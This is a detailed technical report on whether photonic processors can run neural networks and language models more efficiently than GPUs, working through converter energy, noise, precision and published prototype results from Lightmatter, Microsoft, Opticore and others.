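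Storing data as light is just as difficult, because light keeps moving. In a waveguide it covers a metre in roughly 10 nanoseconds, about the shortest time a chip waits for data from DRAM. Even in one of the best waveguides that McMahon cites, which loses 0.06 decibels per centimetre, only a quarter of the light would remain after a metre. Holding a value for a microsecond would take about 100 metres of waveguide, and almost no light would reach the end.

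Materials can store weights that are read with light, but the cells are far larger than electronic ones. The wavelength of the light sets their scale, and Oaks-Leaf notes that this wavelength is more than 100 times the size of a modern transistor. The table compares cell areas from Tait and colleagues and from Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues with the density of TSMC's N2 SRAM.

| Where the weight is stored | Area per weight (µm²) | Weights on an 800 mm² chip |
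|---|---|---|
| Interferometer mesh with heaters | 2,000–20,000 | 40,000–400,000 |
| Microring | 625–900 | 0.9–1.3 million |
| Phase-change crossbar cell | 500 | 1.6 million |
| SRAM, 8 bits | 0.2 | 3.8 billion |

A single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, so it would not fit on any of these optical chips. A model with 100 billion weights would need more than 60,000 crossbar chips. A photonic processor therefore has to load part of a matrix from electronic memory, run as many inputs through it as possible, and then load the next part. Slow heaters are a serious handicap because the weights have to be reloaded repeatedly.

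For each pass, a DAC turns digital numbers into voltages, modulators use the voltages to encode the numbers in light, and photodetectors turn the light into currents. Amplifiers strengthen the currents, and an ADC converts them into digital numbers. Electronics then apply the nonlinear function and store the result in electronic memory until the next layer uses it. Some uses can skip part of this chain because their data start out as light. *Memory in Integrated Photonic Neural Networks* (2026) gives optical sensors and signals in telecommunications fibres as examples. A language model's tokens and weights, by contrast, start out in electronic memory.

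## Does light save energy? The argument premise by premise

A photonic processor can use less energy than a digital chip, but only if its arrays are large, its weights change rarely and its users accept low precision. Multiplying with light takes almost no energy, so most of the energy goes into turning numbers into light and back again. A large matrix spreads that conversion energy over many MACs. Based on published converter figures, a photonic processor becomes more energy-efficient than Nvidia's newest GPU once its arrays are about 40 inputs wide, but that calculation leaves out noise and optical amplifiers. The most detailed design study of 2026 includes both, and its best 4-bit designs use at least four times as much energy per operation as digital chips.

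### Why energy per MAC falls as 1/N

Multiplying a vector by an N by N matrix takes N² MACs, but only N numbers go in and only N come out. A photonic processor therefore needs N conversions by a DAC and N by an ADC, and each MAC bears a small share of them:

converter energy per MAC = N × (DAC + ADC) ÷ N² = (DAC + ADC) ÷ N.

Doubling the width of the array halves this figure. A digital chip has no such saving in its arithmetic. The photonic processor has other costs as well:

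energy per MAC = (DAC + ADC) ÷ N + weight loading ÷ reuse + laser + memory access.

Reuse is the number of input vectors that pass through the device before its weights change. The laser term is the electricity used to produce the light, and memory access means fetching numbers from SRAM or DRAM and storing the results.

Hamerly and colleagues derived a more general version for multiplying an m by k matrix by a k by n matrix:

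energy per MAC = (1/m + 1/n) × input energy + (1/k) × output energy.

If the first matrix holds the weights, n is the number of times each weight is reused. All three dimensions have to be large, because a single small one keeps the energy per MAC high.

### The sum for three array sizes

*Green Light* (Bhatta and Thakkar, 2026) lists published converters that suit a photonic processor. One 8-bit DAC uses 50 milliwatts at 14 billion conversions a second, or 3.6 picojoules per conversion. An 8-bit ADC uses 2.55 milliwatts at 1 billion conversions a second, or 2.6 picojoules per conversion. Together they use 6.1 picojoules, spread over N MACs.

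The other terms need assumptions:

- **Laser:** Hamerly and colleagues assume 0.1 picojoules of light at the detector for each output. Allowing for ten times as much electricity, the laser uses 1 picojoule per output.
- **SRAM:** *An optical neural network using less than 1 photon per multiplication* (2021) treats 100 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule) per 4-bit number as achievable. Reading an 8-bit input and writing an 8-bit output then takes 0.4 picojoules.
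- **Weights:** each weight takes one DAC conversion and one DRAM read at 5 picojoules per bit, and serves 1,000 inputs.

| Femtojoules per 8-bit MAC | N = 16 | N = 64 | N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converters | 383 | 96 | 24 |
| Laser | 63 | 16 | 4 |
| SRAM | 25 | 6 | 2 |
| Loading weights into the device | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Reading weights from DRAM | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | about 510 | about 160 | about 70 |

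Nvidia's Rubin GPU uses 210 to 260 femtojoules per 8-bit MAC at peak speed, and the B200 about 440, based on their rated power, which includes memory. On these figures, a photonic array uses more energy than Rubin at N = 16, about the same at N ≈ 40 and about a third as much at N = 256. Larger arrays would help little because the energy spent on weights does not fall with N, so even an infinitely wide array would be only five or six times as efficient as Rubin.

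Faster converters would help somewhat. Serunjogi, Putra and colleagues (2026), in *MDTransformer*, cite a DAC that uses 1.5 picojoules per conversion, and *Integrated electro-optic attention nonlinearities for transformers* (2026) cites an ADC that uses 1.3. With those two parts, light would break even at an N of about 20. But the table also leaves out other parts of a working device that use energy, such as modulators, the amplifiers behind the detectors and temperature control. Serunjogi and colleagues budget 50 milliwatts for each modulator, more than for the DAC that drives it.

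### The quantum limit

The number of photons that reach a detector varies at random, an effect called shot noise. If the average is n, the typical variation is √n, so a signal 256 times as large as its noise needs 256², or about 65,000, photons. This number depends on the precision of the output, not on the number of products N that the detector adds up, so the light needed per MAC also falls as 1/N.

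Hamerly and colleagues simulated neural networks to find the fewest photons they need. Networks that read handwritten digits needed five to ten photons per MAC with layers of 100 neurons, but only 0.5 to 1 with layers of 1,000. Less than one photon per MAC can be enough because the detector adds up a thousand products before its output is read. AlexNet, a larger network that recognises images, needed about 20. The energy limits range from 0.00005 to 0.005 femtojoules per MAC. The lowest is below the minimum that Landauer's principle sets for a conventional 32-bit multiplication, which is possible because interference between light beams erases no information.

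The figures assume perfect detectors, count only the light's energy and include no source of error except shot noise. Hamerly and colleagues also let the error rate rise to up to twice its noiseless value. At N = 1,000, the converters in the table would use 6 femtojoules per MAC, about 120,000 times the lowest limit. Quantum noise therefore leaves much room for improvement, but it has almost no effect on how much energy a photonic processor would use now.

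### What the largest claims assume

The best-known claims for transformers, the networks behind language models, come from *Optical Transformers* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2023). The team ran multiplications from a small transformer on an optical bench, using a phone display for the inputs and a liquid-crystal panel for the weights. They then simulated whole models with the errors they had measured. In separate simulations with only shot noise, the photons needed per MAC fell almost as 1/d, where d is how many numbers represent each token.

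The team used this scaling in an energy model and estimated that a model with 530 billion weights would be about 140 times as efficient on optical hardware as on Nvidia's A100, and a hypothetical one with four quadrillion weights about 8,500 times as efficient. These estimates assume that the optical hardware loads the weights once and never changes them, that each optical core multiplies by ten million weights at once, ten billion times a second, and that the A100 uses 300 femtojoules per MAC.

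Holding a weight takes 5.6 microwatts in this model, so 530 billion weights would draw 3 megawatts even when idle. To keep the holding energy per MAC low enough, the machine has to run at full speed, doing 5.3 × 10²¹ MACs a second. That is about as many as five million H100s and more than three times the capacity of the largest known AI data centre. A smaller machine would have to load the model in pieces, which takes time and energy. Anderson and colleagues discuss this trade-off and describe a system that is large, fast and efficient at once as an open challenge.

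The estimates in *An optical neural network using less than 1 photon per multiplication* are sensitive in the same way. They divide an ADC energy of 42 femtojoules by 4,096 inputs to get 0.01 femtojoules per MAC. The same formula gives 40 femtojoules per MAC, about 4,000 times as much, for the ADC in the table with 64 inputs.

### Whether arithmetic is the main cost

Light replaces the arithmetic and some of the wiring around it, so it saves little when most of the energy goes elsewhere, as it does in decoding. In the earlier example, an H200 serving 62 users reads 151 gigabytes from its HBM at every step and does about 4.3 trillion MACs. At 5 picojoules per bit, the reads take 6 joules, or 1.4 picojoules per MAC. The H100, which has the same processor, uses 0.7 picojoules per MAC at its rated power and full speed. Even if all of that went to arithmetic, a device whose arithmetic used no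 energy would save only a third of the combined 2.1 picojoules.

Supporters of optical computing reply that light also moves data with little energy. Hamerly and colleagues note that digital chips use most of their energy to move numbers, even when they store those numbers right beside the arithmetic units. Light can carry one input to many rows of a matrix, so the electronics need to load it only once. This saves energy on moving data inside the array, but not on bringing it from DRAM.

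In prefill, a prompt of 8,000 tokens uses each weight 8,000 times, so reading the weights from DRAM takes only 5 femtojoules per MAC. Light can therefore save more energy in prefill and training than in decoding.

Even in favourable cases, where the optics use little energy, memory remains the main energy use. Anderson and colleagues found that optical hardware would spend most of its energy reading and converting data. Serunjogi and colleagues designed a small photonic chip with smaller modulators and without the usual multi-wavelength light source. On-chip memory then dominated both its area and its 0.7 watts of power. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues also say that memory capacity and throughput are difficult to provide. *Towards Topology-Aware Very Large-Scale Photonic AI Accelerators* (2026) reports that the arrangement of the arrays affects how often they read memory. The effect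 is modest with 64 arrays, but in larger grids it determines whether the system stays within its power limit.

### Whether weights stay put

Loading a weight is worthwhile only if many inputs use it. In the decoding example, 62 users share each weight, so a 3.6-picojoule DAC conversion adds an acceptable 58 femtojoules per MAC. Loading time is a bigger problem. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) gives a programming time of 10 nanoseconds to 10 microseconds for compact phase shifters. At five billion vectors a second, 62 inputs pass through in 12 nanoseconds, so a device that takes 10 microseconds to load its weights would compute for only about a thousandth of the time.

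Attention is harder still, because queries and keys both change with the input. A matrix must be broken down into rotations and scalings before an interferometer mesh can use it. Zhu and colleagues report that this takes about 1.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor for a matrix of only 12 by 12. They conclude that such meshes suit only fixed weights.

Designs that encode both matrices with fast modulators avoid this delay, but they use energy for every conversion. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, with queries and keys of 64 numbers each, m and n are 1,024 and k is 64 in the formula of Hamerly and colleagues. The converters therefore use 2 × 3.6 ÷ 1,024 + 2.6 ÷ 64, or about 0.05 picojoules per MAC. That is well below what Rubin uses per MAC at peak speed, if a single device can handle the whole product. But during decoding, one new query is multiplied by the keys of all earlier tokens. Each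 number in those keys is used in only one MAC, so its conversion alone uses 3.6 picojoules, about 15 times Rubin's figure for a complete MAC.

If both matrices contain negative numbers, a design that represents numbers by brightness has to compute up to four products instead of one. Zhu and colleagues put the resulting increase in hardware and energy at a factor of two to four.

Anderson and colleagues reply that attention matters less in larger models, because the feed-forward layers, whose weights are fixed, do a growing share of the MACs. That was a fair description of models at the time, but the work in attention grows with the length of the text, and the simulated models handled only 1,024 tokens.

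### Whether arrays can be large

Large arrays do best under the formula, but optical loss and crosstalk (light leaking from one channel into another) keep arrays small. Meshes, crossbars and microrings are each limited to around a hundred inputs or fewer. Bhatta and Thakkar calculated that a ring-based unit with 128 wavelengths, running at 4 bits and a billion values a second, could serve 17, 35 or 93 rows, depending on the order in which the chip splits, combines and modulates the light.

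The processor has to cut a matrix larger than its array into tiles. On arrays with N = 64, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix becomes 4,096 tiles, each with 64 partial outputs. The processor makes 262,144 output conversions per vector, compared with 4,096 on a single full-size array, and electronics must add 64 partial results to get each final one. The converters use 96 femtojoules per MAC, compared with 1.5 on the full-size array.

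Adding more arrays does not help, because each brings its own converters. In *DxPTA*, Putra, Serunjogi and colleagues (2026) varied the size of a simulated 4-bit accelerator whose arrays are 12 wide. Each extra tile (in their design, a group of arrays with its own converters) raised the power by 26 per cent on average, while an extra wavelength or waveguide inside the arrays raised it by at most 16 per cent. Widening an array therefore adds less power than adding another, as long as the light is strong enough.

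One way around the limit is to add up products over time, as the homodyne design does. The ADC then reads a total only after thousands of products, so k can equal the full width of the matrix even if the device is small. This solves the problem only on the output side, because every weight still needs its own pulse, and the energy for that pulse has to be spread over many inputs.

### Whether low precision is enough

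Each extra bit of precision is expensive in analog hardware. Zhu and colleagues model the power of a converter as

power = constant × 2^bits × conversions per second,

so an 8-bit conversion uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. Shot noise is steeper still, because halving the relative error takes four times as many photons. In the simulations by Zhu and colleagues, energy use rose so fast with the number of bits that they call it a "precision wall".

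A digital chip using 4-bit numbers rounds the inputs and weights but then adds their products exactly. A sum of 64 such products can need 14 bits. An analog device has to read that sum from a noisy signal, so the sum itself contains errors.

In *LightMat-HP*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this with two commercial modulators in a row, which multiply two numbers by dimming a laser beam twice. They used 12-bit and 14-bit converters, so rounding was not the main source of error. For each bit width, they multiplied 200 random pairs of whole numbers. The average error was 0.61, or 7.8 per cent of the product, with 3-bit numbers and 172, or 16.3 per cent, with 7-bit numbers. They judge the optics accurate up to about 5 bits, although the average error at 3 bits is already large enough to make many exact answers wrong.

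To get more precision from the same optics, they slice each number into short pieces. Take 53 × 37. In pieces of 4 bits, 53 is 3 × 16 + 5 and 37 is 2 × 16 + 5. The optics compute four small products, and the electronics combine them:

256 × (3 × 2) + 16 × (3 × 5 + 5 × 2) + 5 × 5 = 1,536 + 400 + 25 = 1,961.

Slicing needs four optical products instead of one, and it magnifies some errors. If the optics return 7 for 3 × 2, the final answer is off by 256, or 13 per cent. Gong and colleagues report errors below 1 per cent for dot products computed in slices.

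Neural networks can tolerate many such errors, which is the main argument for analog hardware. Anderson and colleagues found that their simulated transformers predicted text almost as well as digital ones unless the noise was very strong, and they chose 5-bit inputs, 8-bit weights and 7-bit outputs. They trained the models for low precision, and the largest had 416 million weights, far fewer than current language models have. Low precision also reduces the energy digital chips use. Rubin uses 105 to 135 femtojoules per MAC at 4 bits, half of what it uses at 8.

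### What full designs would consume

In *On the scaling limits of hypermultiplexed photonic tensor cores*, Morison, Al-Kayed and colleagues (2026) combined these effects in one model. Their design uses many wavelengths, several copies of the light and very fast pulses. One set of modulators encodes the weights and another the inputs, and each detector adds up products over time. They searched for the design with the lowest power at each precision, counting the power used by lasers, modulators, amplifiers, receivers, converters and temperature control. They measured precision in effective bits, the number of bits at which rounding would cause as much error as the noise does.

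| Effective bits | Best photonic design (trillion operations a second per watt) | Digital chips at that number of bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.9 | 12 |
| 3 | 2.5 | – |
| 4 | 1.4 | 6.1–12.3 |
| 5 | 0.77 | – |
| 6 | 0.24 | – |
| 8 | 0.025 | 2.8–4.5 |

The digital figures come from Nvidia's H100, B200, B300 and L4 and IBM's NorthPole research chip. Rubin, at 15 to 19 trillion 4-bit operations a second per watt, would widen the gap at 4 bits to more than tenfold. The comparison also favours light because the photonic figures leave out memory and the digital ones include it. So does the measure of precision, since a digital chip using 4-bit numbers makes as little error as an analog device with 4.3 to about 5 effective bits. Many papers on analog computing use a still looser measure that scores the same hardware about 1.8 bits higher.

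Up to 4 bits, receivers and converters take the largest share of the power, 39 to 58 per cent. Above 4 bits, optical amplifiers take 57 to 69 per cent, because the light has to be stronger to stand out from the noise. Morison and colleagues also found that efficiency barely changes between about 10 and 64 wavelengths. The 1/N saving largely disappears because the design has a receiver for every MAC it does per pulse, so the number of receivers grows as fast as the number of MACs. Better amplifiers and lower losses where light enters and leaves the chip would help most. Removing the extra losses of a multi-chip version, for example, made the design 1.6 to 2.1 times as efficient.

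Other simulations are more favourable to photonics. Zhu and colleagues modelled eight 8 by 8 arrays with 12 wavelengths at 8 bits. Conversion and modulation used the most energy, but a design built for changing matrices still beat the B200 in energy efficiency. That result depends on how much energy the converters use. Such an array does 8 × 8 × 12 = 768 MACs per cycle and needs 2 × 8 × 12 = 192 input conversions, one for every four MACs. With the 3.6-picojoule DAC, these conversions would use 0.9 picojoules per MAC, twice the B200's total. Sharing one matrix among all eight arrays would lower that to 0.5. Only the 1.5-picojoule DAC brings the figure below the B200's total, to about 0.4 without sharing and 0.2 with it, and the other components would have to use less than the difference.

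At 8 bits, then, these two studies disagree by a factor of more than 180, since the B200 does 4.5 trillion operations a second per watt and the best design of Morison and colleagues does 0.025 trillion. The studies model different optics, and Morison and colleagues require the noise in the final result to be low enough for 8 effective bits. Their test is more relevant for hardware that has to match 8-bit digital arithmetic.

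Bhatta and Thakkar report the largest gains. Their results for energy multiplied by running time are about a hundred times better than the H100's. But they simulated one request at a time, which leaves a GPU waiting for memory, and they estimated the GPU's performance from its specifications. They expect memory and weight loading to narrow the gains for larger models. They also propose representing each 8-bit number as a train of 256 on-or-off pulses, so that the chip needs no input DACs and its detectors only have to distinguish light from dark. This cut operating energy by about 91 per cent but made the chips more than four times as large.

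### Whether digital chips stand still

Photonic processors have to beat electronic chips that keep improving while the photonic ones are being developed. Hamerly and colleagues compared their 2019 design with GPUs that used 20 picojoules per MAC and specialised chips that used 1 picojoule. Rubin uses 0.21 to 0.26 picojoules per MAC at 8 bits, although part of that gain comes from lower-precision numbers.

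Anderson and colleagues allowed for such progress by assuming that digital chips become ten times as efficient every seven years, or 39 per cent more efficient each year. They argued that an advantage of several orders of magnitude would survive a decade of development. Ten years at that rate would make digital chips 27 times as efficient, reducing the 8,500-fold advantage to about 320 and the 140-fold advantage to about 5. The argument therefore works for the hypothetical quadrillion-weight model but not for models of the present size.

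They add that better electronics also help photonic processors, which depend on converters and memory. More efficient memory helps both kinds of chip about equally, so only better digital arithmetic closes the gap. The efficiency of that arithmetic has improved little at 16 bits since 2024, but at 8 bits Rubin uses about half as much energy per MAC as the B200. Low-precision circuits could improve further. Nvidia's small research chip does 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations a second per watt, or about 21 femtojoules per MAC if a MAC counts as two operations. By the formula of Zhu and colleagues, 4-bit converters in an array with N = 64 would use 6 femtojoules per MAC. Digital arithmetic would then use about three and a half times as much energy as photonic arithmetic, not counting the photonic processor's lasers and amplifiers or either chip's memory. If digital chips improved by 40 per cent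 a year, they would erase that lead in less than four years.

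## What photonic processors have been shown to do

Photonic processors can now run standard neural networks almost as accurately as digital chips, but nobody has published a measurement of one running a large language model on less energy than a GPU. The most complete system, from the American company Lightmatter, does roughly as many operations per watt as Nvidia's H100 at 16 bits, but only a fraction of what the newest GPUs do at 8 bits. Several groups quote much higher efficiency for other devices, but those figures either leave out parts that use a lot of power or assume speeds that nobody has reached.

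### Standard networks without retraining

Lightmatter described its processor in *Nature* in April 2025. According to Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*, the package contains six chips with 50 billion transistors and about a million photonic components. Dumé (2025) reports in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* that four of the chips are photonic cores, each of which multiplies by a 128 by 128 matrix. The other two are digital control chips.

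The processor ran the image-recognition network ResNet, the language model BERT and a program that plays Atari games. The team trained the networks digitally and did not adjust their weights to suit the photonic hardware. Liu, Hua and colleagues report in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (2026) that an 18-layer ResNet kept 97.8 per cent of its digital accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. At that ratio, a network that was 95 per cent accurate digitally would be about 93 per cent accurate on the photonic processor. Liu and colleagues work for Lightelligence, which makes a competing processor, so they have little reason to overstate this one's performance.

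Much of the accuracy comes from a number format called adaptive block floating point. An ordinary floating-point number has its own scale, but in this format a block of numbers shares one scale, set by the largest number in the block. For example, dividing the block 0.02, −0.05, 0.1 and 0.04 by 0.1 gives 0.2, −0.5, 1 and 0.4. The analog circuits therefore receive numbers that fill their range, and the electronics multiply the result by 0.1 afterwards.

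The outputs need a similar correction. Each row adds up 128 products between −1 and 1, so the total could be anywhere from −128 to 128, but products with random signs mostly cancel, and a typical total is only about ±4. An 8-bit ADC covering the full range would have steps of 1, which is too coarse for such small totals. Amplifying the signal eightfold before it reaches the ADC shrinks the steps to 0.125 and cuts off only the rare totals beyond ±16. These numbers are illustrative, but Lightmatter uses this method to gain precision without a more power-hungry ADC.

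Together, the four cores hold 65,536 weights. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would fill them 256 times over.

### Operations per watt, counted alike

The processor does 65.5 trillion operations a second using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light, or 0.82 trillion operations a second per watt of total power.

Comparing this with a GPU depends on how each company counts operations. Nvidia counts a MAC as two operations, but Lightmatter does not say how it counts. One pass through all four cores does 65,536 MACs, so a billion passes a second would give 65.5 trillion MACs a second. This matches Lightmatter's reported number of operations, which suggests that it counts a MAC as one operation. In Nvidia's terms, the efficiency would then be 1.65 trillion operations a second per watt. If Lightmatter counts as Nvidia does, the processor makes only half a billion passes a second and its efficiency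 stays at 0.82 trillion.

Differences in how operations are counted can change a comparison severalfold. In *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*, Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026) compare Lightmatter's 0.82 trillion operations a second per watt with 5.65 trillion for Nvidia's H200, which makes the GPU look seven times as efficient. But Nvidia's figure includes a doubling for sparsity. Without it, the H200 does 2.8 trillion 8-bit operations a second per watt, and its lead falls to 3.4 times. If Lightmatter counts a multiply-accumulate as one operation rather than two, the lead is only 1.7 times.

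The comparison also depends on precision. At 16 bits, the H100 does 1.4 trillion operations a second per watt, so Lightmatter's processor is 0.6 to 1.2 times as efficient. Rubin does 1.7 to 2.2 trillion, which makes it 1 to 2.7 times as efficient as Lightmatter's processor. At 8 bits, the H100 is 1.8 to 3.5 times as efficient as Lightmatter's, and Rubin about 5 to 12 times. The 8-bit comparison is probably fairer, because digital chips can usually run networks such as ResNet and BERT at 8 bits with little loss of accuracy. The photonic format is also less precise than true 16-bit floating point, because the numbers in a block share a scale and the analog result contains noise.

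The power figures also cover different parts. A GPU's rated power includes its HBM, whereas Lightmatter's six chips include no DRAM. The company does not say whether the 78 watts cover any memory or the host processor. The 1.6 watts is the power of the light. If the lasers need ten times as much electricity, as the previous section assumed, they use 16 watts, which lowers the efficiency by 15 per cent.

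Lightmatter built servers that hold up to eight of these processors. Eight would use about 640 watts and do 524 trillion operations a second, or 1,050 trillion if a multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. That is between half and all of the 16-bit speed of a single H100, which uses 700 watts. Each photonic core measures 14 by 25 millimetres, so the four in each processor cover about 1,400 square millimetres, compared with 814 for the H100's die. Per square millimetre, the H100 does 13 to 26 times as many operations.

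Larger arrays would improve the comparison. Dumé reports that the team thinks the design could scale to a 512-by-512 array on a single die. Such an array would hold 16 times as many weights per core, but nobody has built one.

### Answers within nanoseconds

Some photonic processors are designed for speed on small problems rather than efficiency on large ones. Lightelligence's PACE (Photonic Arithmetic Computing Engine), described in *Nature* alongside Lightmatter's processor, has a 64 by 64 array and more than 16,000 photonic components. It solves optimisation problems such as max-cut, which means splitting the points of a network into two groups so that the links between the groups have the greatest total weight. A network of 64 points can be split in about 9 × 10¹⁸ ways.

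PACE represents a split with 64 beams of light, each on or off. The optical array multiplies this pattern by the weights of the links and adds up the results. Electronic circuits compare each sum with a threshold and produce a new pattern of on and off beams, which goes back through the array. The cycle repeats until the pattern stops changing. Without randomness, this search can get stuck in a poor solution. A little noise from the analog hardware helps it escape, and the team sets the amount by adjusting the laser power and amplifiers.

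Dumé reports that PACE can solve an Ising problem, the physicists' version of the same task, in 5 nanoseconds, 500 times faster than the best GPU-based systems. Liu and colleagues report 3 nanoseconds per cycle and an advantage of two orders of magnitude. Only one full cycle fits in 5 nanoseconds, so that figure probably describes the quickest case, and problems that need many cycles take longer.

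GPUs are also a weak baseline for this task. PACE does 4,096 MACs every 3 nanoseconds, or about 1.4 trillion a second, on one-bit inputs. An H100 does about 500 trillion 16-bit MACs a second, but only by working on thousands of numbers at once, and a 64-point problem leaves nearly all of it idle. A small digital circuit designed for the same task would be a harder test. Neither Dumé nor Liu and colleagues report PACE's power use, so the results are evidence about its latency but not its energy use.

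MIT EECS reports that an MIT chip, which keeps signals as light between layers, completed the main computations of a small classification task in under half a nanosecond, with more than 92 per cent accuracy.

*Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, *Nature*, September 2025) describes a Microsoft computer that also works in a loop. It uses light to multiply by the weights and analog electronics to apply the nonlinear function. Because both steps are analog, the signal does not have to become digital between rounds, which avoids most of the conversions that dominate the energy use of other designs. According to the Microsoft team's chapter in *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025), the same hardware handles both neural networks and optimisation problems but is not a general-purpose computer.

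The machine described in *Analog Optical Inference on Million-Record Mortgage Data* (2026) has only 16 optical channels, and therefore 256 weights of 9 bits each. Each pass takes about 20 nanoseconds. A network with four blocks of 256 weights would run one block at a time, taking 80 nanoseconds per round. The loop settles after about nine rounds, or 720 nanoseconds. The paper also tests blocks 48 channels wide, three times as wide as the existing hardware.

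Microsoft's machine does 256 MACs every 20 nanoseconds, or about 13 billion a second. To match the H100's 8-bit efficiency at that speed, it would have to run on 9 milliwatts, less than a fifth of what the fast DAC in the previous section uses. Any claim that this design uses less energy per MAC than a GPU is therefore a projection for a much larger machine.

### Noise and accuracy

Meyer and colleagues, from Heidelberg University and two companies, show in detail how noise affects a photonic processor. Their device fits in a standard 19-inch rack and is programmed through PyTorch, a common tool for building neural networks. Its array has nine inputs and three outputs, giving 27 weights.

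In a single pass, the outputs were wrong by 19.4 per cent on average. Averaging four runs of each calculation cut the error to 10.9 per cent, close to the halving that purely random noise would give. With further averaging, the error levelled off at about 3 per cent, mainly because the device could not set its weights exactly.

The team first adjusted the networks digitally, adding simulated noise so that they would tolerate errors of this size. A network that recognises handwritten digits then got 98.1 per cent right with averaging and 91 per cent without it. On CIFAR-10, a larger network got 72 per cent of 400 images right. Part of the loss in accuracy came from cutting the network's larger matrices into pieces that fit the small array. When electronics add 100 partial results, random errors grow only tenfold because many cancel, but an error that is always in the same direction grows a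 hundredfold. Running just the final layer on a digital processor raised the accuracy by 6 per cent.

The prototype is far from competitive on speed or energy. Reloading its 27 weights takes 62 milliseconds, and the CIFAR-10 network has about 212,000 weights, so loading them all once takes about eight minutes. Meyer and colleagues attribute the delay to the control electronics, not to the modulators. They project that the device would use 2.5 watts for 27 billion MACs a second, or 0.022 trillion operations a second per watt. The H100 is about 130 times as efficient at 8 bits. The best accuracy required averaging over four passes, which would make the gap four times as large.

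Running an array faster also makes it less accurate. *On-chip 1 TOPS Hyperdimensional Photonic Tensor Core* tested a chip on Iris, a classic data set for telling three species of flower apart. The chip classified 93.3 per cent of the flowers correctly at 10 to 30 billion values a second per channel, but 83.3 per cent at 60 billion. A chip's reported top speed and best accuracy may therefore come from different experiments.

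*A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller errors. Lithium niobate is a crystal whose effect on light changes with an applied voltage, so the chip needs no heaters and uses almost no power to hold a weight. The 16 by 16 chip handles negative numbers by using two wavelengths for each input, one for positive values and one for negative ones. To multiply −0.8 by 0.5, the chip sends light of strength 0.8 on the negative wavelength. The weight steers a quarter of that light to one detector and three quarters to another. The readings are 0.2 and 0.6, and subtracting the second from the first gives −0.4.

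The team measured 8.2 bits of precision over 1.28 million multiplications. This corresponds to about 6.4 effective bits, because they used the looser measure common in analog computing.

The chip did the matrix multiplications of BERT-mini, a small four-layer transformer, in pieces of 16 by 16, while electronics did the rest. On 200 news items, split equally among four categories, the photonic version scored 90.5 per cent and the electronic one 93 per cent. That is 181 correct answers against 186, a difference small enough to be partly chance. The team also trained a tiny network on the chip itself to separate two classes of points. It reached 94 per cent accuracy on the 200 examples used for training.

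### What the highest efficiency figures cover

Ren and colleagues calculate an efficiency of 47.6 trillion operations a second per watt, about five times Rubin's at 8 bits, but they state that this is not the efficiency of a whole system. It counts only the 1.07 watts that the 32 input modulators absorb and leaves out the lasers, the modulators' drive circuits, the converters and the memory. The calculation also assumes a rate of about 50 billion pulses a second, based on the modulators' bandwidth and not on running the network at that rate.

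The figure also counts the two wavelengths' operations separately, although together they produce one signed product. With each MAC counted as two operations, as is usual, 256 MACs at 50 billion pulses a second make 25.6 trillion operations a second, not 51.2 trillion, and the efficiency falls to 24 trillion operations a second per watt. The DACs driving 32 modulators at that pulse rate would use 2.4 to 5.8 watts, at the 1.5 to 3.6 picojoules per conversion in the previous section. Including them lowers the efficiency to between 3.7 and 7.4, below Rubin's 7.6 to 9.7, even without counting the power for lasers, ADCs or memory.

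The largest array so far is the 256 by 256 device from the company Opticore, which sends both weights and inputs as pulses of light. Zhou, Xue and colleagues (2026) report in *Homodyne Photonic Tensor Processor exceeds 1,000-TOPS* that each of its 65,536 detector units covers less than 0.0064 square millimetres, so the array is about half the size of an H100's die. Lithium-niobate chips turn the numbers into light, and a silicon chip multiplies them. The device reached up to 7 bits of accuracy on 8 by 8 channels at 120 billion pulses a second, and 6 bits on 256 by 100 channels at 20 to 128 billion pulses a second.

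The speed of 1,000 to 6,000 trillion operations a second follows from the number of channels and the pulse rate. Multiplying 256 × 100 channels by 20 billion pulses a second and 2 operations per pulse gives about 1,000 trillion. At the upper end, the device would be six times as fast as an H100 at 16 bits. But using 256 by 100 channels takes 356 separate streams of numbers, and the system has only 64 transmitters. This is probably why Hamerly called the 1,000 trillion a "potential" throughput when he presented *Large-Scale Photonic Homodyne Tensor Processor* (2026) in July.

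Zhou and colleagues also give an efficiency of 330 trillion operations per second per watt with packaging that chip factories already offer. At that efficiency, one pulse through the full array would use about 400 picojoules for its 65,536 MACs. Each pulse needs 512 input conversions, so each conversion could use at most 0.8 picojoules, even if nothing else used energy. The 8-bit DACs in the previous section use two to five times as much. If their energy halves with every bit removed, 6-bit versions would use 0.4 to 0.9 picojoules. The efficiency is therefore possible only with low precision, the best converters, and lasers and ADCs that together use no more than the remaining half of the 400 picojoules.

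Opticore has since renamed itself Ceres Compute and now claims up to 100 times the energy efficiency of conventional processors. GeekRadar's *Ceres puts light to work in an AI chip* (2026) notes that the announcement does not identify the system used for comparison or include end-to-end measurements.

### The results side by side

The table counts a MAC as two operations throughout. Lightmatter has a range because its own way of counting is unclear.

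| System | Array | Precision | Task and result | Speed (trillion operations a second) | Trillion operations a second per watt | What the power covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightmatter (April 2025) | four of 128 × 128 | 16-bit block format | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10: 97.8% of digital accuracy | 65.5–131 | 0.82–1.65 | processor and light; memory unclear |
| Lightelligence PACE (April 2025) | 64 × 64 | 1-bit inputs, 7.6-bit accuracy | optimisation problems, 3 ns per cycle | 2.7 | not stated | – |
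| Microsoft (September 2025) | 16 × 16 | 9-bit weights | small networks and optimisation, 20 ns per pass | 0.026 | not stated | – |
| Heidelberg (April 2026) | 9 × 3 | 11% error after averaging | digits 98.1%, CIFAR-10 72% | 0.054 | 0.022 | projected total, mostly electronics |
| Opticore (April and July 2026) | 256 × 256, with 256 × 100 tested | 6–7 bits | Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights | 1,000–6,000, potential | 330 | estimate, not a measured system |
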